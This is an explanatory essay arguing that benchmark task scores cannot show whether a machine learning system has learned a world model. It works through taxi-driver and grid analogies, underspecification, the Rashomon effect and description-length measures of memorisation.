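# Why task scores do not show whether an AI system has learned a world model

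## What a world model is and what a task score measures

A world model is a learned representation of some part of the world that a system can use to work out what would follow from a given action or event. A task score is a system's average success on a set of tasks. A high score does not show that a system has learned a world model, though researchers and developers often take it as a sign of one. For example, suppose that one taxi driver has memorised a route to every address on the company's list, while another has learned the city's map and works out each route from it. Both reach every address they are given, so the dispatcher cannot tell from their success rates which driver knows the map. When the city closes a bridge, the driver who knows the map takes another bridge, but the driver who memorised routes gets stuck on every trip that used to cross the closed one. In 2024, Vafa and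 colleagues tested a similar question with a sequence model (a network that predicts the next item in a sequence) trained on taxi rides in Manhattan.

### Environment, state, policy and score

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The *environment* is the system that a model or agent deals with: its states, the actions possible in each, and the rules by which states change. A *state* is everything about the present situation that matters for what can happen next. For the taxi drivers, the position and heading of the car belong to the state, and so does the closed bridge, but the colour of the car does not. An *action* is anything the agent can do in a state, e.g., turn left. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next, and a transition model assigns probabilities to such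 steps:

P(next state | state, action)

The formula gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. For a left turn at a junction, a transition model might assign a probability of 0.95 to the car being in the side street a moment later and 0.05 to it still being at the junction behind a stalled lorry. The formula omits earlier events because the state already includes anything from the past that still affects what happens next.

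Agents rarely have access to the full state. A driver, for example, sees the street ahead but not the traffic jam three streets away. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (Fei-Fei Li and World Labs, 2026) describes the resulting loop, in which an agent acts, the action changes the state, and the agent receives a partial view of the new state, the *observation*, which informs its next action. This is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent has to estimate the state from its past observations and actions.

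A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation. It may be a lookup table or involve a long calculation over imagined futures, and it need not contain a world model. The *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each step, such as 1 on arrival at the right address and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, points out that when the task changes, the designer must define a new reward and an agent trained this way must learn its policy from scratch. A transition model would still be usable after a change of destination, because the streets would be the same.

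The *task score* is average success, reward or accuracy on a fixed set or distribution of tasks. For a language model it may be the share of exam questions answered correctly, and for a robot the share of attempts in which the cup ends up on the shelf. The score depends on which tasks are included, and it does not record how the system achieved any single success. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standard reinforcement-learning benchmarks measure task success rather than the quality of a world model, so a memorised policy may do very well on them. The paper contrasts this with what a person knows about their own kitchen. Someone who cooks there regularly can estimate from the steam when a covered pot will be done, notice that the knives have moved to another drawer, and plan the order of steps for several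 recipes at once. The number of dinners they served would be poor evidence of these abilities, even though the dinners may well depend on them.

### Three things that go by the name

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality, trying out an action in the model before risking it in the world. Researchers have since used the term "world model" for quite different things. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. Three uses of the term matter for interpreting task scores.

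In its oldest sense within machine learning, a world model is a component that predicts the results of actions. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built a video game agent from a large world model and a small controller. They first recorded observations from the game and trained one network to compress each frame into a short list of numbers. A second network learned to predict the next list from the current one, the action and a running memory of earlier steps. They then trained the controller to choose actions using the outputs of the other two networks. The predictive network could imitate the game, so the controller could also practise inside the imitation. Oh calls this kind of model *explicit* because it is a separate part of the system, and a user can give it a state and an action and get a prediction. Users therefore don't have to infer from the agent's score that the model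 exists, but its existence doesn't show that its predictions are accurate.

The term "world model" also covers video generators. OpenAI's Sora turns a text prompt into a film clip, and Google DeepMind's Genie 3 produces a scene frame by frame while a user steers through it. World Labs calls such systems renderers because they output pixels for people to look at. It says the buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from above but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through the streets below. World Labs has an interest in this contrast because it sells a rival product that outputs three-dimensional geometry. But the Shanghai team, which has a different approach to defend, also warns that a generator can produce strikingly realistic futures and still be an unreliable simulator if it loses track of hidden state or of cause and effect. The team places Genie 3 some way beyond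 plain renderers because it responds to actions. *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (2026) notes that a video model with no representation of actions may be called a world model, while some would deny the label to a small model that supports effective planning in a simple environment.

The most disputed use of the term "world model" concerns systems that nobody designed to contain one. When a network learns to predict the next word in a text or the next move in the board game Othello, researchers ask whether it has also formed an internal stand-in for the environment. Such a world model is *implicit*, meaning that observers attribute it to a system trained for something else. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) tries to make this attribution precise. It says that a network contains a world model if some simple function,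 such as a linear one, turns the network's internal activity into a simplified description of the state of the world. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner's network might receive camera images, and a simple function might recover the robot's position on a floor plan from the network's activity. The function has to be simple because a complicated one could work out the description itself. The model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function can extract the same description directly from the input, in this case the camera images. If one can, the data already supplied the description and the network merely passed it on.

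Li and colleagues require only that the network represent the current state, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. This is a weaker requirement than in the drivers' case, where knowing the current street would help little without knowing where the next left turn leads. A stand-in for the environment's states and rules has to represent both the current state and the effects of actions.

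### A narrow and a broad reading

In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count at least six kinds of research object called "world models". They sort the uses of the term into two readings and regard neither as obviously illegitimate. On the narrow reading, which they also call decision-theoretic, a world model predicts what would happen if an agent took certain actions, and can be used to compare courses of action, including ones that nobody takes. On the broad reading, a world model is anything that predicts or generates future states of the world, whether as video, symbols or some internal code.

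The two readings differ partly because predicting what will be observed is different from predicting the effects of an intervention. Suppose a network trains on dashboard recordings of careful drivers. It may become very good at predicting the next few seconds of such recordings and still be wrong about what happens when a car turns the wrong way into a one-way street, because careful drivers don't do this and so the recordings never show it. The network is a good world model on the broad reading, but on the narrow reading it is flawed, because a planner might need to predict the result of such a turn.

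Yu and colleagues find that papers often support a claim of the narrow kind with evidence of the broad kind, which they call "claim/evidence mismatch". They accept judging a video generator by its videos, but object when good-looking video is used as proof that a robot can plan with the model. The same criticism partly applies to task success. When a robot improves after practice inside an explicit world model, its final success rate depends on that model, the reward estimates, the learning algorithm and the selection of training data. A single success rate is therefore weak evidence of how good a world model is, even when one is certainly present. The inference is even weaker for implicit world models, because their presence is itself in doubt.

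### Training data, held-out data and the test distribution

A system may do well on examples it has already seen, so developers normally divide their data. They train the system on the *training data* and measure its score on *held-out data*, which are examples from the same source that they kept out of training. In the drivers' case, the company might teach a new driver 900 addresses from its customer list and test the driver on another 100 from the same list. A driver who had only memorised routes would fail this test, unless the new addresses were next door to the old ones.

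Held-out data of this kind still come from the *training distribution*, meaning the same source with the same mix of easy and hard, common and rare cases. A test outside the distribution makes a systematic change, such as using a different city, closing a bridge, or making journeys ten times as long. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) illustrates why the distinction matters with a toy problem in which a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The moons were smaller than the stars, and the object's position was also correlated with its category, so a network could succeed by using shape, the number of white pixels, or position. Testing on held-out pictures from the same source cannot distinguish between these rules, because they all give the right answers there. The standard network that Geirhos and colleagues trained used position, whereas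 people generally use shape.

Testing the network on pictures with objects of random size would expose a rule that counts white pixels, but not the rule the network actually learned, as long as stars and moons stayed in their usual places. A test outside the training distribution therefore excludes only particular alternative rules, and someone has to think of each one first.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an even smaller example. The task is to accept strings that consist of a run of zeros followed by an equally long run of ones, and the training data are all strings of zeros and ones up to four symbols long. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists these two strings fits every training example but wrongly rejects 000111 and all longer strings of the right form. Held-out data cannot reveal the error, because the training set already contains every string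 of the permitted length. The list may even be shorter to write down than the general rule, so a learner that favors short descriptions could choose it. Both examples are artificial and were designed to make this kind of error possible. They show that a system can get a perfect score with the wrong rule, but not how often this happens in systems of practical size.

### The thesis and its rivals

The thesis is that a task score alone cannot show whether a system has learned a world model or reached the score in some other way. A system could reach the same score without a world model in three main ways.

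*Memorisation* means storing answers case by case, so success depends on having seen the case or a near copy. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts the next board position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. The game is small enough for the table to cover every sequence, which makes the program perfectly accurate, but it seems unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game.

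A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on the test distribution without following the environment's own rules. Position is a shortcut in the stars and moons example. If all the addresses in a taxi driver's examination happened to be near tram stops, a driver who always followed the tram tracks would be using a shortcut. Testing the driver on new addresses from the same list would not reveal it, because those would be near tram stops too.

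*Curriculum overfit* is a high score that comes from training on tasks chosen or generated to resemble the test, without matching ability on other kinds of tasks. For example, a driving school might notice that examiners mostly ask for routes between hotels and railway stations, and drill its pupils on thousands of invented trips between them. Even if the pupils had never seen an exam question in advance, their scores would be a poor guide to how well they could find their way to a farm at the edge of the city.

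More than one of these explanations can apply to the same system, and they can apply even if it has a partial world model. A driver, for example, may have a good mental map of the city centre but rely on a few memorised routes in the suburbs. A high score is just as compatible with having a world model, so the thesis does not imply that high-scoring systems lack one. The thesis also concerns the score alone. Someone who also knows what the training data contained, or how varied the tasks were, may be able to infer much more.

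The distinction matters in practice because people use scores to predict behaviour in conditions nobody has tested. For example, a developer tests a robot in some rooms and sells it for use in others. Li and colleagues observe that the crucial question in disputes about world models is often whether high performance could carry over at all beyond the current test distribution. The Shanghai team adds that, for physical systems, the most important events, such as safety-critical failures and rare faults, may never appear in a fixed body of training data. A test set drawn from the same source would presumably lack them too. The question matters much less when future use will closely resemble the test. A company that serves one list of addresses in a city where no bridge ever closes could hire either driver.

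## Why very different models can earn the same score

The argument that a task score alone cannot reveal a world model has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A score depends only on how a system behaves on the tested cases.
2. Systems with different internal models can behave alike on those cases.
3. The same systems can behave differently on cases outside the test.
4. Therefore the score does not identify the model.

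The two taxi drivers satisfy all three premises, but such examples are easy to invent. We need experiments to find out whether trained networks also satisfy the premises.

A score is an average of marks for answers, so it depends only on behaviour, and two systems that give the same answers get the same score. A grader who also marks the working sees more of the behaviour, but nothing else. A score on a random sample does support predictions about other cases from the same source. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) note in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a language model with 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another such sample. The argument therefore depends on cases outside the test distribution, such as trips after a bridge has closed.

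### The Rashomon effect

Evidence that different models can score alike predates deep learning. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, imagined a statistician who has 30 variables and wants to make predictions from the best five. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and usually many of the equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations as an illustration. Two of them share one variable and the third shares none with either, so each implies a different set of important variables. He called this the *Rashomon effect*, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, each time from new random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

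The *Rashomon set* contains every model h, within some chosen class, whose error is at most a small amount ε above the lowest achievable:

error(h) ≤ lowest error + ε

*Position* (2026) notes that the set of models that earn the same score can shrink when the researcher changes the class of models. The set also shrinks when the tasks are varied enough, and under some conditions success may require a world model.

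*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways that different models can earn the same score. They may make the same number of mistakes but on different cases, or they may reach identical answers in different ways. The second is harder for a tester to detect, because even comparing the answers case by case would not reveal the difference.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, deliberately produced different models with the same score. In their simulation, a taxi has to deliver passengers without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy for finishing five jobs and trained 100 networks to imitate it, using the same data but different random starting weights. They compared the networks using a model checker, which computes every state a policy can reach and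 the probability of reaching it, rather than a sample of runs. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and finished all five jobs with probability 1. But these 82 differed in which inputs influenced their choices most. For example, the fuel level mattered more than the taxi's position in some of them and less in others.

### Underspecification

Two rules can agree on every tested case and disagree just outside the tested range. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) gives the example of y = |x| between −1 and 1. A triangle wave that repeats this V shape forever fits that range equally well, but at x = 2 the first rule gives 2 and the wave gives 0.

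Gross and colleagues found such disagreements in five of their identically behaving taxi policies when they raised the number of jobs. The table gives each policy's probability of finishing all jobs:

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.0 |
| E | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.0 |
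| Optimal policy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A buyer who tested the policies on five jobs but needed them to handle seven would have had no basis for preferring B to A. Five policies in one small simulation are a limited sample, but the comparison is unusually clean because the model checker had ruled out any difference in the original environment.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many different models with about the same held-out score. Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everybody is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate

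β − 1/D

Early case counts show how fast an epidemic grows, which depends on β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. They don't determine β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infectious with the first pair and only about 1.5% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the epidemic model itself, so the equations they fitted had the right form. Their forecasts still depended on the starting value of D in the fitting procedure, and models that fitted the early data identically could predict peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. So even an explicit world model with the right structure can earn an excellent score and make very inaccurate forecasts.

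The same team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. On ordinary test pictures the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was at best a weak predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. For pictures with altered brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Models with nearly equal scores on ordinary pictures can therefore differ much more on some kinds of altered pictures than on others.

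D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures that every trained copy of a model would share. As an example of the latter, they cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped to predict the diagnosis in the training data, so a classifier that ignored them would have scored lower, and a developer who picked the highest score would have picked the wrong rule. With underspecification, the right rule may score as well as the wrong ones, and which one training produces depends on chance.

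However, models that work differently inside can still behave identically. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour. Both draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked, and the other learned to copy the finished picture through ordinary training. A tester can check every pixel, so the networks have no untested part of the picture to disagree on. Yet the bred network reuses single mechanisms for regularities such as symmetry, while the trained one handles the picture piecemeal.

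Both networks produce the skull, so this difference appears only when somebody alters them. Changing one particular weight in the bred network makes the skull's mouth open smoothly, whereas changes to the trained network tend to garble the picture. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained both kinds of network on part of a picture and found that the bred kind preserved the rest much better, provided the new material suited its existing structure. The idea that large models share the trained network's weakness is still a hypothesis.

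### A predictor that knows nothing of the board

A nearly perfect score can still leave a lot of room for a wrong model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a game called cumulative Connect-4. The board is a vertical grid with seven columns and n rows. Two players take turns dropping a disc into any column that isn't full until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, because nothing else affects which moves are legal.

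Now take a predictor that gives each column a probability of 1/7 as the next move, whatever has happened so far. It has no information about the board at all. But a move is illegal only when its column is full, so all seven of its predictions are legal in any state without a full column. Each column can hold between 0 and n discs, which makes n + 1 possibilities, and in n of them the column still has room. There are seven columns, so the share of states with no full column is

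(n / (n + 1))^7

For n = 1000, the share of states with no full column is (1000/1001)^7, or about 99.3%. In most of the other states only one column is full, so a random choice among the seven is still legal six times out of seven. Averaged over all states, the predictor's move is legal with probability 1000/1001, or about 99.9%.

The example needs a tall grid, because the formula gives only about 34% for the six rows of an ordinary Connect-4 set. The calculation also counts all states equally, while in an actual game the columns fill up towards the end. A tester who looked only at the last few moves of each game would quickly find the predictor's errors, but would already have to suspect that it ignores the board.

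### Exactly right and nearly right prediction

A predictor that always identifies exactly which next moves are legal also recovers all the legal sequences of moves. Vafa and colleagues treat the environment as a *deterministic finite automaton*: a finite list of states, with a rule that gives either the next state or a rejection for each state and move. The environment's *language* is the set of all legal sequences of moves. A predictor recovers the language if, after every legal history, it gives positive probability to all the legal continuations and no others. It satisfies *exact next-token prediction* if the same holds for single moves (a token is one item in a sequence, here a move). The paper's Proposition 2.3 states that the two properties are equivalent.

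A single move is itself a continuation, so a predictor that recovers the language must get single moves right. Conversely, a longer continuation is legal exactly when each of its moves is legal at the point where it comes, and the predictor can produce it exactly when it gives each of those moves a positive probability. So a predictor that gets single moves right at every step also gets longer continuations right.

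"Exactly right" here means that the predictor allows every legal move and excludes every illegal one, even if its probabilities are wrong. A common, less demanding test checks only whether the network's most probable move is legal, so a network could pass it by knowing one legal move in each state. The proposition is consistent with the general argument because it requires exactness after every legal history, which leaves no untested histories on which two predictors could differ. Even then, it concerns only what the predictor can output, so an enormous table of all legal games would also satisfy it.

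Nearly perfect prediction carries no similar guarantee. At n = 1000, the constant predictor's next move is legal in almost every state, but its chance of producing a legal full game is about 1 in 94 billion. A full game has 7,000 moves and is legal only if each column occurs exactly 1,000 times. Most states permit the same next moves, so checking the next move rarely tests knowledge of the state. For example, an empty grid and a grid with 500 discs in one column both permit any move for the next 500 turns, so a predictor could confuse them for that long without making an illegal move. Only a longer sequence can distinguish such states, which is why Vafa and colleagues base their metrics on distinguishing sequences.

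### Is the same true of every test?

A critic may object that this is ordinary underdetermination, the point from the philosophy of science that more than one theory fits any finite body of evidence. A driving examiner sees a candidate on only a few streets, but we don't conclude that driving tests are worthless. If underdetermination is a reason to dismiss task scores, it seems to be a reason to dismiss school exams and physics experiments as well.

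The critic is right that the mere possibility of a rival explanation proves little. What matters is how likely the rivals are, given how the system came about. Bayes' rule makes this precise for a world model and one rival:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(score | world model) / P(score | rival)

If both would certainly earn the score, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. Suppose that of every 100 trainee taxi drivers, 60 learn the map, 20 memorise the routes and 20 learn neither. A perfect score excludes the last group, so the probability that a driver knows the map rises from 60% to 75%. But the odds that the driver learned the map rather than memorised the routes are still three to one. The score is evidence that the driver knows the map, but the company can interpret it only because it knows something about how trainees learn.

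Mancoridis and colleagues explain in a similar way why exams work on people. A haiku can be misunderstood in countless ways, but people misunderstand it in only a few, such as believing that the lines have five, eight and five syllables, so a handful of questions can expose their mistakes. The same questions are a valid test of a language model if it can misunderstand haiku only in the ways that people do. The team asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and equally often when asked to edit one. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems, but they do show that a question that reliably tests whether people understand a concept may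 not do so for language models.

For networks, the odds before the test depend on *inductive bias*, the kind of function a learner tends to settle on when many fit the data. The taxi policies and the 50 image classifiers are direct evidence of this bias, because in each case the same training procedure produced the rival models. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes to measure underspecification by counting how many distinct models can be trained on a problem. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) compare the question to the step from Kepler to Newton. Both could predict the planets' orbits, but only Newton's laws also give the forces. A network they trained on simulated orbits predicted the orbits well, yet it behaved as if different laws of gravity applied to different samples of data.

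Other models could earn the same score but are not worth much worry. A program that multiplies correctly except when one factor is 7,391,822 would pass almost any arithmetic test, but we have no reason to expect training to produce it. The constant predictor in cumulative Connect-4 is a more serious candidate, though it looks just as artificial. When a network learns from games on a very tall grid, counting discs reduces its average error only slightly, so training may well end before it has learned to count them.

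## Memorisation and compression: how to tell them apart in principle

A program that multiplies correctly except when one factor is 7,391,822 is longer than a program that simply multiplies, because the exception needs extra code. Length can also help to separate memorisation from learning, because a list of stored answers grows with every new case while a rule that covers all the cases stays the same size.

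### The two-part code

Suppose that Alice and Bob both have a list of questions, but only Alice has the answers, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can send a model that predicts the answers, followed by the corrections Bob needs wherever the model is wrong or unsure. The total is the *description length* of the answers under that model:

description length = L(model) + L(answers | model)

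L(model) is the number of bits it takes to write down the model, and L(answers | model) is the number it takes to write down what the model fails to predict. If the model gives an answer probability p, that answer takes −log₂ p bits. That is 0 bits if p = 1, 1 bit if p = 1/2, and about 6.6 bits if p = 1/100, so confident mistakes add many bits. This scheme is a *two-part code*, and the *minimum description length principle* is to choose the model with the smallest total.

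Grünwald (2004) points out in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* that there is only one reasonable code for the data once the model is fixed, but no obvious code for the model itself. A model that takes three lines in one programming language may take thirty in another. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) shows that some two-part codes are universal, meaning they compress any data at least as well as any other two-part code, up to a constant that does not depend on the data. The constant hardly matters when there are millions of answers, but it can determine which of two models is shorter when the problem is small.

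### Four ways to cross a grid

Imagine a 10 by 10 grid with an open passage between every pair of neighbouring cells. The task is to travel from any cell to any other by a shortest route. There are 100 × 99 = 9,900 such trips, and the test includes all of them. Four quite different systems score 100%.

One system stores a full route for every trip, and each route goes along the row first and then along the column. Two columns picked at random are 3.3 steps apart on average, and so are two rows, so the average route is 6.6 moves long. There are 10,000 pairs of cells (including each cell paired with itself), which makes 66,000 moves. Each move goes in one of four directions and takes 2 bits to store, so the routes take 132,000 bits.

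A smaller system stores only the next move for each combination of cell and goal, which takes 9,900 × 2 = 19,800 bits. It saves space because routes to the same goal overlap. Another system stores a map, with one bit for each of the 180 possible passages, and a program that searches the map for a shortest route. The program might take 250 characters of ordinary code, or 2,000 bits. The smallest system follows the rule "step towards the goal, along the row first", which fits into about 60 characters, or 480 bits, and needs no table or map.

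Now build a wall between the fifth and sixth columns, with a gap only in the bottom row. This closes nine passages. Trips within either half still work, and so do trips that start in the bottom row and cross through the gap. The other 4,500 trips run into the wall. If nobody updates anything, all four systems drop to 5,400 successes out of 9,900, or about 55%. The system with the map fails as often as the others (assuming that its search also prefers to move along the row first), because its map still shows the passages as open. But the systems differ greatly in what it takes to repair them:

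| What the system stores | Size, 10 by 10 | Size, 20 by 20 | Repair after the wall goes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A route for every trip | 132,000 bits | 4,256,000 bits | 4,500 routes |
| The next move for every cell and goal | 19,800 bits | 319,200 bits | 900 entries |
| A map and a search program | 180 bits + program | 760 bits + program | 9 bits |
| "Step towards the goal" | the rule | the rule | a new rule |

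The new routes include detours, so the store of routes grows to 189,000 bits. In the table of next moves, the wrong entries are those for getting from each of the 18 cells beside the wall to the 50 goals on its far side. Nine bits of the map change, and the search program stays the same. An agent that bumped into the wall could make these changes to the map itself, one passage at a time.

The rule has no entry for a passage that could be corrected. A programmer could add "if the goal is across the wall, go to the bottom row first", but this addition is short only because the wall is straight. Each of the 900 exceptions would take 14 bits to identify the cell and goal and 2 bits for the move, so listing them all would take 14,400 bits. If the closures were irregular, the map and search program would soon be the shortest description of the trips.

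The example shows that memorisation is a matter of degree. The table of next moves stores a separate answer for each case, but it is less than a sixth of the size of the stored routes because it uses a real regularity of the environment. The difference becomes clearer on larger grids, since doubling the side multiplies the size of the stored routes by about 32, the table by about 16 and the map by about 4.

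It also shows that the shortest description of the test data need not be a world model. On the open grid, a map does not improve the score and takes at least 180 bits in the format above, so a learner that favours short descriptions would choose the rule, which contains no information about passages. This preference makes a learner less likely to store routes, but it favours the map only when the trips include enough closed passages.

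### Parameters are not bits of description

A neural network can provide a short description of data even if it has millions or billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers (or weights) that training sets. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) shows this using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Sending the labels without any model takes log₂ 10 bits each, or 199,000 bits in total. Sending a network's weights at 32 bits each takes more than 8.6 million bits, not counting the labels. But with a more efficient code, the sender can transmit all the labels in 4,100 bits, and the receiver ends up with a trained network that classifies 99.5% of new images correctly.

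In *prequential* or *online* coding, Bob trains the network himself, so Alice never has to send its weights. They agree in advance on the network's architecture, its starting weights and the training procedure, including the random seed. Alice sends the first few labels without a model. Both train on these labels and get identical networks. Alice then uses her network's predictions to encode the next batch, and Bob decodes it with his copy. Both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat the process until Bob has every label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) likewise calls straightforward codes for the parameters of deep networks highly inefficient and offers online coding as one of two alternatives.

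The total is the sum of the learner's errors as the data arrive:

prequential length = sum over all labels of −log₂ p(label | network trained on earlier labels)

Suppose the network gives the right answers for four yes-or-no labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 in turn. Encoding the labels then takes 1 + 0.74 + 0.32 + 0.15 = 2.21 bits. If the finished network gives every right answer a probability of 0.9, encoding the same labels with it would take only 0.61 bits. Blier and Ollivier interpret the difference, here 1.6 bits, as how much information about the data the trained weights contain.

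On the grid, a learner that memorises whole routes can only guess on each new trip, so every move takes 2 bits to encode. After all 9,900 trips it has used 132,000 bits, exactly the size of its store. A learner that discovers the rule after 50 trips has used fewer than 700 bits by then and needs almost none afterwards. Prequential coding can therefore distinguish memorising from discovering a pattern without any change to the environment, though it cannot tell whether the learner has found the rule or the map, because a learner with either would predict all the remaining moves.

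Random labels are the extreme case of memorisation. A network can reach 100% accuracy on training images with random labels, but Blier and Ollivier show that almost no such set of labels can be compressed, because there are far fewer short messages than sets of labels. For any given code, the chance of saving more than 11 bits is below one in a thousand. A perfect training score is therefore possible without compression.

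The prequential length also depends on how the network learns. Large networks often predict poorly at first. One of Blier and Ollivier's networks needed 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, before its total code length fell below that of sending the labels without a model. The calculation requires the record of a training run, so an outside tester who has only the finished model cannot do it.

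In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) examine whether the difference between the prequential length and the finished network's code length for the labels measures the size of the model. They prove that, on average, this difference is at least the description length of the trained weights, relative to the weights that the same procedure would produce from other possible labels. The proof assumes that the network fits nearly all its training labels and that many different sets of labels could have led to the same weights. The proof can fail when a network memorises so strongly that its weights almost identify the labels, which is the case of most interest here.

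Yang and colleagues also trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10. The difference correlated at about 0.92 with the gap between training and held-out performance, much more strongly than an earlier measure of the information in the weights did. The result supports prequential coding as a way to detect memorisation, but it does not extend to altered environments, because the training and held-out images came from the same source.

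### Which account a network learns

If networks favour short descriptions, the two-part code should predict when they learn a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested this prediction. For N examples, the expected cost of a rule is

L(rule) + N × (bits per example that the rule leaves unexplained)

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per example unexplained, while the environment's rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.2. With 1,000 examples, the shortcut gives the shorter total description, at 600 bits against 1,200. The totals are equal at 3,000 examples, and beyond that the environment's rule gives the shorter one.

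Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, apart from some noise. In one set of runs, the digit's colour was also correlated with the answer. In another, each picture contained a small watermark identifying its source. A network could use the watermark to predict the answer better than from shape alone, but only if it had memorised a whole bank of watermark patterns. The researchers estimated the description length of each rule by prequential coding and calculated how much data should make a network switch from one rule to another. The predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.976 with those observed in trained networks.

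With more data, the networks switched from colour to shape, as hoped. But in the runs with watermarks, more data made them switch from shape to the watermarks, which would be useless for pictures from a new source. So collecting more data from the same sources can remove one shortcut and introduce another. With very few examples, memorising them may be the shortest option, and Marty and colleagues call it the rational solution in that case.

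The agreement is impressive, although the task was small and its cues were easy to separate. The actual networks also changed gradually and used a mix of cues near the switching point. The estimates of L(rule) came from how quickly networks learned each cue, so a "short" rule here is one that this kind of network learns easily, which may not be short when written as a program.

### How much a network can store

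A lookup table can hold any finite set of answers if it is large enough, but a network of a given size has limited room. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, set out to measure how much. They first needed a definition of memorisation that excludes general ability. A language model that correctly completes "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" may have stored the answer or may be able to calculate it, so reproducing a training text proves little. They therefore compare the trained model with a *reference model* that represents the general pattern of the data. The *unintended memorisation* of a text x is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond the reference:

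memorised bits = L(x | reference) − L(x | reference and trained model)

In practice, the last term uses whichever of the two models gives x the higher probability. If the reference needs 100 bits to encode a sentence and the trained model needs 30, the trained model has memorised 70 bits. If the trained model needs 120, it has memorised none.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise by training it on data with no pattern to learn. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carries 11 bits and a sequence 704. Since no sequence helps to predict another, a model can compress the data only by memorising it. The researchers trained models with the GPT-2 architecture and roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets until the number of memorised bits stopped rising. The average capacity was 3.51 bits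 per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the size of the weights added only about 9%. A model with 6.86 million 16-bit parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 sequences.

These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to use the weights. They also vary with the set-up. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which used a different method. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the random-data method to its own family of transformers and found about 0.8 bits per parameter.

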